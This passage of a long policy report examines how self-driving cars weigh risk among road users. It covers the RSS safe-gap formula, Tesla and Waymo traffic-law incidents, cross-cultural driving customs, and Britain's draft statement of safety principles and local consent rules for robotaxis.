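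The curves that convert a crash into harm also need checking in each country, because they come from American records and the same impact may do more damage where cars are older. How to correct them is a question of evidence rather than values. If a ministry raised the harm figure for cyclists because it wanted cars to be more careful around them, it would be presenting a value judgement as a measurement.

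Hölzer asks whether different moral views mean that manufacturers will have to develop a version of their cars for each country. A planner with adjustable weights makes this cheaper, but the case for separate versions is still weak, because Krügel and Uhl found very similar attitudes to everyday risk in eight countries, and the Munich survey had too few participants from outside Germany to show a difference. Geisslinger and colleagues leave open how far cultural adjustments would be permissible. An EU country could not simply choose the selfish setting, since cars there are not allowed to rank people outside the car below its passengers when lives are at risk.

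### Errors that act like weights

The planner can divide risk fairly only if it estimates risk correctly. It accounts for uncertainty about where people will move, but not for the chance that its sensors have missed someone. It also has no data on how many people are in another car. Its predictions assign some probability to places where a vehicle cannot go, which makes collisions on the road seem less likely than they are.

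Such errors can favour one group. If the planner underestimates harm to cyclists by half, it in effect counts each cyclist as half a person, even if every published weight is fair. The team found one such bias in the crash records, where impacts on the driver's side looked worse than those on the passenger's side because the passenger seat is often empty. They corrected this by treating both sides alike.

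Blame is even harder to estimate. A car may detect a vehicle swerving but not the child it swerved to avoid, and then give less weight to that driver's safety. Geisslinger and colleagues mention a similar case, a pedestrian who runs into the road to escape an attacker. A cautious regulator could set r to zero until cars can recognize such cases. The planner would lose little, since the simulated benefits did not depend on responsibility.

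### Driving systems with no weights to set

Some driving systems have no cost function that an official could inspect. In an end-to-end system, a single neural network turns camera images into steering and braking, usually after training on recordings of human drivers. How it treats cyclists depends on millions of internal numbers, none of which is the weight on a cyclist's safety. If the drivers in the recordings passed cyclists closely, the network will tend to do the same.

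Developers can still influence the network by training it on different recordings or penalising certain mistakes more heavily in training. But these penalties affect the finished car's behaviour only indirectly, so doubling one may not double the car's caution. Developers could also add a separate program that checks the network's chosen path against a cap on risk. This would limit the danger to any one person, but the simulations suggest that it would do little to change how risk is shared.

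Geisslinger thinks making manufacturers disclose their ethical settings would be of little use for such systems, and suggests testing their behaviour in scenarios where the ethical principles conflict. Such tests would work for any kind of software, but they would have to cover thousands of scenarios because a selfish car is so hard to recognise in any single one. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a pass. Hölzer points out that testing a system that learns from traffic requires a precise definition of ethically acceptable behaviour, which nobody has yet produced. With learned systems, the value judgement therefore moves from the cost function to the training data and the test.

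### Whether anyone can encode human values

A more general objection comes from van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, who argue that full alignment between autonomous robots and human values is impossible in theory and in practice. They give four reasons:

- Whoever chooses the values may not represent everyone.
- A short list of values is vague, while a long one contains conflicts.
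- Values change over time.
- Engineers may be unable to express values in software with all their exceptions.

They write mainly about robots that keep learning new skills and goals after leaving the factory. A trajectory planner has a fixed task, so the fourth problem is less serious for it. A survey of 247 mostly German volunteers shows that the first problem applies in full.

Van Lier and colleagues argue that the remaining risk is acceptable only if it is limited, publicly justified and open to revision. They compare the designer's task to that of a playground builder, who cannot stop children from falling but can keep injuries small with soft ground and low platforms. They add that majority support is not enough if a small group bears most of the danger without information, alternatives or compensation.

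A planner with published weights can meet these conditions better than one whose priorities nobody can see. The cap limits the risk, people can debate the specific weights, and a software update can change both. A car's planner cannot avoid value judgments. Even the standard planner, which ignored risk entirely, divided harm between people, and it caused five times as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the combined planner did.

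## Driving style and local traffic customs

A self-driving car trades caution against progress when it decides how much room to leave, how long to wait at a junction, whether to keep to the speed limit when nobody else does, and whether to break the small rules that local drivers break. People on the road can see this driving style, but not the weights in the car's planner behind it. Too much caution can cause crashes, because drivers who don't expect the car to stop may run into it.

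At American four-way stops, drivers from every direction must stop and then take turns. When two cars arrive together, the one on the right should go first, but in practice the more assertive driver often does. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), journalist Katherine Bindley recalls that robotaxis from Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used to let the other driver go every time. That is polite, but it can mean a very long wait at a busy junction.

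### A formula for the safe gap

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to express this balance mathematically. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at the driving-technology company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents it as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. RSS has five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

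For the first rule, they imagine the worst case that a driver should reasonably expect. The front car suddenly brakes at a rate f. The rear car takes a time t to respond, and may be speeding up at a rate a until then. It then brakes at a rate b until it stops. If the rear car starts at speed v₁ and the front car at v₂, the smallest safe gap is

d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / 2b − v₂² / 2f.

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

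Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, so it travels 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s before braking. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance falls to 38.5 metres and the safe gap to 23.9 metres.

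The table also includes two stricter assumptions about the front car. The last column shows how many cars per hour one lane could carry if every car were five metres long and kept exactly this gap.

| Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at up to | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43.2 m | 1,500 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 23.9 m | 2,500 |
| 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 28.9 m | 2,100 |
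| 6 m/s² | no limit | 48.9 m | 1,300 |

Assuming the car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 lets two-thirds more cars through. But the car must then brake harder in an emergency, which is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous if someone is following too closely. On a wet road, it may not be able to brake that hard.

The assumption about how hard the front car brakes matters just as much. If a car keeps a gap of 23.9 metres and the one in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car can still hit it at about 28 km/h. A developer could rule this out by setting no limit on the front car's braking, but then the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that normal traffic could not flow that way. They also say that a car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust would be over-cautious "for most societies" and would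 block traffic.

So someone has to decide which dangers a car may ignore. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into formal logic, treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts. Two countries could use the same formula with different numbers, either because their people accept different risks or because one has icier roads.

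### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set these values. The main technical standard, IEEE 2846, does not set them. According to the working group's page at IEEE, an international engineering association, the standard defines a minimum set of assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider. For example, a developer must assume how hard the car in front may brake, but the standard does not specify whether that should be 8 m/s² or 10. A companion guide from IEEE (2024) describes ways to find and check suitable values.

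Companies that build self-driving systems played a large part in this work. Jack Weast of Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, chaired the group for more than two years, and IEEE (2022) lists a Waymo employee as acting chair and an Uber employee as secretary after that. Their expertise was useful. But unless a national regulator steps in, developers decide how much room their cars leave, so two companies could follow the standard and still leave different gaps on the same street.

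### Red lights in Strasbourg and Nagoya

Reasonable assumptions about other people also depend on where the car is. Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, filmed pedestrians at three crossings in Strasbourg, France, and four in Nagoya, Japan. All seven had traffic lights and a speed limit of 50 km/h. The team filmed each site for an hour a day on six days and randomly selected two ten-minute periods from each day. In these periods they recorded 5,445 times pedestrians crossed the road, 3,814 of them in France.

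In Strasbourg, 41.9% of pedestrian crossings were on red, compared with 2.1% in Nagoya. These figures include many pedestrians who arrived on green and had no reason to break the rule. Among those who arrived on red, 76.3% crossed anyway in Strasbourg and 5.7% in Nagoya. The presence of other people also made a difference. In an earlier study by the same team, pedestrians with nobody nearby crossed on red 67% of the time in France and 6.9% in Japan.

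The difference is far too large to be chance, but one city per country is weak evidence about France and Japan as a whole, and Pelé and colleagues suggest repeating the study elsewhere in both. The figures also don't measure how likely someone is to step in front of a moving car, since people who cross on red usually wait for a gap in the traffic.

A developer who moved a car from Nagoya to Strasbourg would still have to change its predictions. Even with the same weight on collisions, the car should slow down more often in Strasbourg because a person at the kerb is more likely to step out. This is a difference in circumstances, and hardly anyone would object to the car taking it into account. But it is not by itself a reason for the car to obey red lights less strictly.

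### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla let its cars copy the rolling stop, also known as a California stop, in which many American drivers slow down at a stop sign without quite stopping. It added this behavior in October 2020 to the test version of Full Self-Driving, a system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. According to *Tesla recalls 54,000 models with FSD beta for rolling stop functionality* (Hill, 2022), the car could pass through at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if seven conditions held, and only at all-way stops, where traffic from every direction has to stop.

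According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla discussed the function with NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on a recall the next day. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and a software update disabled the function. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues".

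Fifteen months without a known crash is weak evidence that the function was safe, because crashes at walking pace are rare and people often don't report them. Musk may still have been right that it was safe in most places where the cars used it. But its safety depended on the car detecting people, and a pedestrian who steps out because cars must stop there can't know that the software sometimes doesn't stop the car. Tesla had also made this choice for thousands of cars at once.

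The problem continued after the recall. A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles. Fortune's *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (2023) lists incomplete stops at stop signs and driving above the speed limit among the reasons.

### Letting the driver choose the style

Tesla also lets drivers pick a driving profile. In late 2025 the profiles ran from Sloth to Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often. Drivers could cap how far the car would exceed the speed limit until Tesla removed that setting in July 2026, according to SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding*.

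These settings are close to the knob that Paté-Cornell imagined, and they raise the same question of liability. In August 2026 police in the town of Parker stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver blamed the software, and the police replied that the driver is legally responsible whatever system is switched on. This is a fair reading of the law, because a driver can always take over. But when Tesla removed the limit, drivers lost one way of avoiding a fine and remained just as responsible.

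Cyclists cannot choose the driving profile of the Tesla behind them. In *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*, Sinkewicz (2026) reports that a Belgian road-safety group tested Full Self-Driving around Brussels. The group found that the system broke the speed limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested and tried to overtake cyclists where this was illegal. Cities tend to set 30 km/h limits to protect pedestrians and cyclists, so speeding there shifts risk onto them.

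Passengers in Tesla's robotaxis are not driving, so the company's choice of speed matters more. In October 2026, NHTSA was reviewing a petition claiming that the robotaxis speed in active school zones. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that the agency put the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles.

### Waymo becomes more assertive

Waymo's cars were initially so cautious that they got stuck behind double-parked vans, and the company then set out to make them "confidently assertive". In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager at Waymo, said that this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

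Ludwick's example is a delivery truck stopped in the lane. American drivers may not cross a double yellow line, but they also may not obstruct traffic. A human driver would go round the truck, and now a Waymo does too. This is a good argument for crossing the line, because the car cannot obey both rules and waiting helps nobody. It doesn't cover everything people have seen the cars do. Police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn, and Bindley watched one change lanes without signalling. Someone also reported a rolling stop, though Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully.

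The change has helped some people more than others. A regular passenger told Bindley that she now takes Waymos downtown, which she used to avoid because the cars got stuck. A pedestrian said he was caught off guard when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed its bonnet. He guessed correctly that the company had changed the programming, but he had no other way of finding out.

### School buses

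American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. No car hit anyone in these incidents. Waymo's safety chief said in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

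Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December, but the violations continued. Both districts asked the company not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. Austin repeated the request in January and said it was considering legal action. A school district can collect videos and complain, but it has no authority over when robotaxis run.

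There is no good evidence that the more assertive driving caused the violations, and the best-documented case suggests a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes this account from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, so a program trained to imitate the other five would also have broken the law.

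The mistake was factual, but how the system handles possible mistakes involves a value judgement. Waiting for a bus whose lights are off delays the car by perhaps a minute, while passing one whose lights are on may kill a child. By the reasoning behind the medical threshold, the car should wait even when it is quite unlikely that the lights are on, and one remote worker's answer may not be enough to justify driving on.

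NHTSA is still examining whether the recall worked, in a query it opened in November 2026 that covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

A separate crash near a school in Santa Monica, California, shows how much the choice of speed can matter. On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a stopped vehicle, and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

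That comparison covers reactions, not whether 17 mph was the right speed on a street full of parents dropping off children. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so with the same braking over the same distance, a car travelling at slightly under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching her. Nobody could have known that one mile per hour would matter, and no speed above walking pace is completely safe. But RSS's rule about limited visibility is meant for streets like this, and NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools at these times of day.

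### Moving to Tokyo and London

Companies that take their self-driving cars abroad often talk about learning local driving customs. Waymo began in Tokyo in April 2025 with 25 cars driven by staff from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu, who later supervised the cars as they drove themselves. Waymo's head of business development said the company needed to understand "what makes the driving here unique" (Claims Journal, 2025). In September 2026, Waymo announced plans for a driverless service that would grow to around 100 vehicles, and said the cars had "learned the streets like a local" (*Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*).

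Professional taxi drivers are a sensible choice of teacher, since they know the streets and can lose their licences for driving badly. But Waymo has not said whether its cars leave smaller gaps or wait longer for pedestrians in Tokyo than in Phoenix, so it is hard to tell what changed.

Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, told Koopman in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* that sirens differ between cities and that flashing and solid lights have different meanings. Waymo also trains with the local police. Most of this is about reading the surroundings correctly, which doesn't require changing how the car weighs safety against delay. In April 2026, the company's co-founder said that the core driving AI was "generalizing very well" to London, according to Semafor's *Waymo pilots autonomous cars in London*. This suggests that Waymo sees little need for a separate driving system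 for London.

Some customs are harder for self-driving cars to learn than how to respond to sirens. Many London streets have room for only one car, and drivers who meet there decide who gives way by flashing their lights, waving or edging forward. *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports a taxi driver's account of a traffic jam near Tower Bridge in August, which started when two self-driving cars met from opposite directions on such a street and neither could get out until the safety drivers took over. The account comes from one man whose trade competes with robotaxis, but the failure is plausible, and extra caution by both cars would only have made it worse.

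Chinese companies will face the same problem. Baidu has begun early tests in London with Freenow, a taxi app owned by Lyft, after years of running robotaxis in Chinese cities where drivers have quite different habits.

### Which habits to copy

The main argument for copying local habits is that other people can then predict what the car will do. Drivers rely on each other to follow local customs, and a car that ignores them can cause crashes without being legally at fault. There is also a democratic argument that a company from California should not tell people in Tokyo or London how to drive.

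Local driving customs are not democratic choices, which weakens the democratic argument for following them. Drivers created most of these habits, but pedestrians and cyclists bear much of the risk. Different habits also do not prove that people want different levels of risk, since Krügel and Uhl found similar attitudes across countries. Bad driving in a city may be due more to poor enforcement or bad roads than to what people there want.

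Copying local drivers also gives up part of the reason for having self-driving cars. An expert interviewed in The National's *Are driverless cars the answer to London's chaotic roads* (2026) accepted that the cars must not bring the network to a halt, but added that "they've got to do better than us". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one death per million hours of driving and thought society would expect machines to reduce it to one per billion. That rate will be much harder to achieve if the cars speed and tailgate like the drivers around them, however quickly the cars react.

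The most useful test of whether a self-driving car should copy a local habit is probably whether the habit puts other people at risk. If drivers on a narrow street expect the car nearest a passing place to reverse, a robotaxi should do the same, because everyone gets through sooner and nobody is in more danger. If drivers in the same city pass cyclists too closely, the car should leave more room, because copying them would save its passenger a few seconds at the cyclist's risk. Rolling stops and speeding near schools also fail this test. British law takes a similar approach, since its benchmark is a careful and competent driver rather than an average one.

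Speed on fast roads is the hardest case. If everyone on a motorway is driving 10 km/h over the limit, a car that keeps to the limit forces others to brake or overtake, and it isn't obvious whether that is safer than matching the traffic. Where matching the traffic is safer, the government can raise the limit after a public debate, which is better than each company quietly deciding how far over the limit its cars may drive. Large fleets will also change the customs they are supposed to fit into, because a few hundred robotaxis driving at the limit on single-lane streets set the speed for everyone behind them.

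## Britain's safety principles and local consent

In Britain a minister decides how safely a self-driving car must drive, but has to consult on the standard first. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car may drive itself unsupervised only if it passes a self-driving test. It must be designed to travel without anyone controlling it or monitoring the road in case they need to step in, and it must be able to do so "safely" and "legally".

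The Act defines "safely" as travelling to an acceptably safe standard and "legally" as travelling with an acceptably low risk of breaking a traffic rule, so both definitions contain a value judgement about what is acceptable.

The Automated Vehicles Act requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles and give it particular weight when deciding whether a car can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without the cars. The transport secretary must consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and road safety, and the statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it.

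### From three standards to one

The standard goes back to a four-year review by the Law Commissions, the independent bodies that advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the paper that opened the latest consultation, they proposed three options:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
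- safer overall than the average human driver.

The first option is stricter than the third because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose, with invented figures, that such people drive 10% of all miles and cause 40 of every 100 crashes. Careful drivers then have 60 crashes over the other 90% of miles, or about 67 over the distance in which drivers as a whole have 100. A car that only matched the average would therefore crash about 50% more often than a careful driver. The second option focuses on blame, so a car could arguably meet it while failing to avoid a child who runs into the road.

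Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In January 2022 the Commissions recommended that the transport secretary set the standard, which would leave the value judgement to an elected politician.

The government of the time then proposed a standard of "competent and careful". In its consultation, 56% of respondents supported the proposal and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one.

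The phrase became law in 2024. A speaker quoted in *What's it like behind the wheel of an AV?*, published by the IMI, the motor industry's professional body, credited this to amendments by Labour, then in opposition, and by members of the House of Lords. The speaker said that the phrase had already been in road safety law since the 1980s and had always been very subjective. After 2024, the public could ask for a higher standard or help explain this one, but it was too late to ask for a lower one.

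### The call for evidence

From June to September 2025, the government asked 39 questions about how to use the principles, describe the standard and measure safety. In its summary of the answers, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department counts 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. The organisations included 11 safety and road-user groups, nine insurers, seven developers or manufacturers and seven trade bodies, but no disability group and no university.

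That gap matters because several respondents warned that the cars' sensors may fail to recognise children, wheelchair users and people with guide dogs.

Respondents were again divided on the standard. Some thought it too low because it allowed the present number of deaths to continue and was too lenient for machines that see more than people do and never get distracted. Others thought it struck a reasonable balance between safety and getting the cars onto the road. Opponents of a higher standard expected longer checks, higher costs and fewer companies entering the market, and one respondent feared that the cars would become too cautious.

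Respondents agreed far more on fairness. Of the 59 who answered the question, 85% wanted a principle on equality and fairness between road users. These percentages come from organisations and individuals who chose to reply, many with a commercial or campaigning interest, so they are poor evidence of public opinion.

### Six workshops in three places

The Department also commissioned workshops with members of the public. *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes their methods as deliberative. In deliberative methods, participants have time to learn about a subject and discuss its trade-offs before giving an opinion. The workshops were similar to citizens' juries in this respect, but the groups gave no verdict.

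The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), written by the consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility, reports on workshops with 45 drivers and 39 non-drivers. The participants came from Leicester, a large city; Stirling, a small one; and the villages around Acle in rural Norfolk. Each place had one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers. The groups watched a video about self-driving cars, questioned an expert, discussed road incidents and ranked kinds of safety evidence. Participants also filled in a survey about a week before their workshop and again about a week after it.

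This exercise was smaller than Traverse's *CAV public acceptability dialogue*, an earlier government project on self-driving vehicles, for which over 150 people in five places each attended three workshops in 2018.

The participants understood "careful and competent" in very different ways. One thought half of all drivers qualified, while others wanted it to mean the top 5%. Most participants who drove believed most British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the Leicester non-drivers agreed. Non-drivers mostly encounter cars as pedestrians, cyclists or bus passengers, so they have more reason to notice bad driving.

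They also disagreed about how cautious the cars should be. Some rural drivers feared that self-driving cars would frustrate other motorists and provoke unsafe driving if they followed every rule rigidly. Rural non-drivers wanted the cars to keep very closely to the Highway Code, the official guide to using British roads, and non-drivers in Stirling wanted them to go slower than human drivers.

Before the workshops, 33 of 87 people thought "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for self-driving cars. Afterwards, 61 of 84 did. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure, whose number fell from 39 to 14.

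The organisers influenced this big shift by showing participants a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above average and presented it as the "golden standard". The researchers acknowledge that this may have encouraged more support than the phrase alone would have, and that people accepted the benchmark only once they understood it was higher than average. The 61 were therefore endorsing a very high standard, and their answers are weaker evidence of support for one only somewhat above average.

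Participants were clearer about who should check the cars. Of 84 participants, 35 chose independent certification or audits as the evidence they would trust most, and 16 chose crash and injury records from real roads. No participant suggested that companies should set the standard.

### The draft principles

The government published ten draft principles on 17 June 2026. Most describe ordinary good driving, such as obeying traffic law, keeping control of the car, responding to hazards and adapting to the weather. Three involve harder value judgements.

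Principle 6 is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all. They should try to minimise risk to their occupants and other road users, while avoiding any "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group. This wording allows a group's risk to rise if the rise is not disproportionate. In its explanation, the Department sets a stricter standard, that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group, which means no group's risk may rise.

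The difference could decide whether a car passes. In the Munich simulations, the risk-sharing planner protected pedestrians and cyclists better than the selfish one, but did a third more harm to people in other vehicles. If ordinary traffic did as much harm to each group as the selfish planner, the risk-sharing planner would fail the stricter test. Under the draft principle, a minister would have to decide whether a third more harm to people in other vehicles was disproportionate. The draft also has no equivalent of the German and EU ban on weighing age or sex in an unavoidable crash.

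Principle 7 calls for particular care around the people most at risk in a collision, including pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, and older and disabled people. This supports leaving a cyclist more room even if the passenger arrives later. But like the IEEE standard, it leaves the figures to developers, so an inspector would have to judge compliance from how the car drives.

Under Principle 10, designers should take account of the territory where the car will operate. Any comparison with human drivers should use sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers in similar places and circumstances. In the invented example, using these drivers lowers the figure to beat from 100 crashes to 67. Using similar places also prevents a company from presenting safe driving on wide American roads as proof that its car is ready for London. The benchmark is hard to measure because crash records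 don't show how many miles careful drivers cover without incident. One respondent to the call for evidence questioned whether anyone could identify those drivers.

### The UN regulation and the case for a higher standard

The Act allowed ministers to set a standard higher than careful and competent driving. They chose an "equivalent" standard, largely to match a new United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) regulation on automated driving systems.

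The regulation sets common rules for approving these systems, so that manufacturers don't have to prove the same thing differently in every country. The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must have a system for managing safety and submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Assessors also examine how the manufacturer tests the car in simulation, on tracks and on roads. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the cars and report on their performance. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the regulation in June 2026, and the Department expected it to come into force in early 2027.

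Several respondents to the call for evidence, many of them from industry, asked Britain not to add requirements of its own. The Department agrees with them on the standard. It argues that nobody has defined a level above "careful and competent", and that a higher standard could impose extra demands on developers, which would delay the safety benefits.

The first reason is weak. The Department admits that the call for evidence produced no clear definition of "careful and competent" either, yet it described that standard through behaviours. It could have described a higher standard the same way, for instance by using the advanced driving test that a workshop participant suggested.

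The argument about delay is better, but it depends on the figures. Suppose that cars meeting the lower standard would save 30 lives a year from now on, while cars meeting a higher one would save 50 a year but arrive two years later. The lower standard would be ahead until the end of the fifth year, when both would have saved 150 lives, and the higher one would be ahead after that. Starting with the lower standard and raising it later would be better than either policy, if ministers actually raised it. The lower standard also risks losing public support. The Department cites research by DG Cities which found that a higher standard could make people significantly more willing to accept the cars.

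### Waymo's crash record

The Department uses Waymo's record in the United States as evidence that self-driving cars can already do better than the average driver. In the company's own research, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Waymo now puts the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 95%, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*.

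If differences this large held in Britain, it would hardly matter whether Waymo was compared with the average driver or the careful one. In the invented example, an 85% reduction would leave 15 crashes, while careful drivers would have 67.

But under the Department's Principle 10, American results are not enough to show how the cars would perform in Britain. The Department also accepts that these results come from one operator and may not apply to others. The data for both studies came from Waymo, and workshop participants distrusted safety information from companies.

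Sceptics consider the comparisons with human drivers misleading and think the cars have driven too few miles to settle the matter, according to *How safe are robocabs?* from the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises London's mayor. Jeffrey Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, also questioned operators' safety claims in evidence to the Assembly. The American record is a good reason to let such cars attempt the British test, but it does not replace that test.

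### Why there is no number

One respondent to the call for evidence and one workshop participant suggested a numerical standard, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or performance similar to that of the safest few per cent of drivers. The Department rejected this, mainly because British fleets will for some years be too small to provide enough data.

A rough calculation supports the Department. Suppose the limit were the EU's indicative figure of one death in ten million hours. A fleet with exactly that death rate would average three deaths in 30 million hours of driving, with about a 5% chance of none. To show with 95% confidence that it met the limit, a fleet would therefore need about 30 million hours without a death. Fifteen cars running ten hours a day would take nearly 550 years to drive that long, and a thousand cars would take about eight.

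The Department adds that safety varies between kinds of road, that some police forces have had problems recording collisions, and that crash figures are available only after the cars are on the road. These are good reasons not to require cars to meet a numerical target before they are allowed to drive. They are weaker reasons to reject a target for later years, when fleets are larger, or one based on minor collisions, which are much more common than deaths. The transport secretary already has to report on the cars' safety every year, and the government's road safety strategy sets a numerical target for the roads as a whole, a 65% cut in deaths and serious injuries by 2035.

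### What the public changed

Public input most clearly affected the form of the principles. Respondents and workshop participants mostly described good driving as a set of behaviours, and the Department built the draft around five themes it found in their answers: control of the vehicle, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. The workshop researchers had recommended this approach. The public wasn't the only influence on the form, since British driving examiners and vehicle inspectors had already drawn up their own list of behaviours for self-driving cars.

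The government had planned the fairness principle before it asked the public. PACTS (2024), a parliamentary advisory group on transport safety, points out that notes published alongside the original Bill mentioned a principle to protect vulnerable road users. Still, the 85% support probably helped to keep it in. Most respondents also wanted it to cover all road users, as the draft does.

The public had much less influence over the level of safety. Many people told ministers they wanted a higher standard, but ministers chose the one in the UN regulation. The workshop researchers also recommended defining robust outcome measures while developing the statement, but the draft has none beyond the two general aims in the Act.

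The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the government does not appear to have published its response yet. The transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the government would seek its approval for the final version in 2027. The government expects the rest of the system to be ready in the second half of that year.

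### What a city can refuse

A separate scheme, in force since 15 May 2026, lets companies apply earlier for permits to carry passengers in self-driving vehicles. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, a national body, handles the applications. If a service in England resembles a taxi or minicab service, the agency can't grant a permit without the consent of the local authority that licenses taxis.

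The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), a guide for these authorities, explains how consent works. The authority has six weeks to give or refuse consent. If it refuses without giving written reasons, or doesn't reply in time, the law treats it as having consented. An authority that wants changes, such as a smaller service area or different pick-up points, has to negotiate them before the six weeks begin.

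The Act doesn't list acceptable reasons for refusing, so an authority can consider congestion, local transport plans or empty cars circling between trips. The authority doesn't have to assess whether the vehicle drives safely, because national agencies do that. A city can keep a robotaxi service out, but it has no formal power to set how much room the cars leave for cyclists.

By early September, no company had completed the first stage of this process in London, as Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. Uber and the British company Wayve started carrying paying passengers that month under ordinary minicab licences, which require a human driver who is legally responsible and ready to take over. Transport for London (TfL), the capital's transport authority, approved up to 15 vehicles for one year, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee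 responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026).

In California, state agencies decide whether driverless taxis may operate. In August 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, although city officials objected. An English city could stop a similar service by refusing consent.

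State control can still be strict. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's motorways after several incidents, including one in which three cars drove into a construction zone. Waymo had recalled 3,900 cars in June over a fault that could cause this. After the ban, it suspended motorway rides in the rest of the country too. But local bodies elsewhere in the United States can also have little power. Austin's school district, for example, could only ask Waymo to stay off the roads at school times.

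The case for local control is that residents know their streets and live with the traffic and the danger. The case against it is that a council could block a safer service to protect local taxi drivers, and that companies may face different demands in every town. The British scheme partly addresses the problem of differing demands by keeping the technical safety test national.

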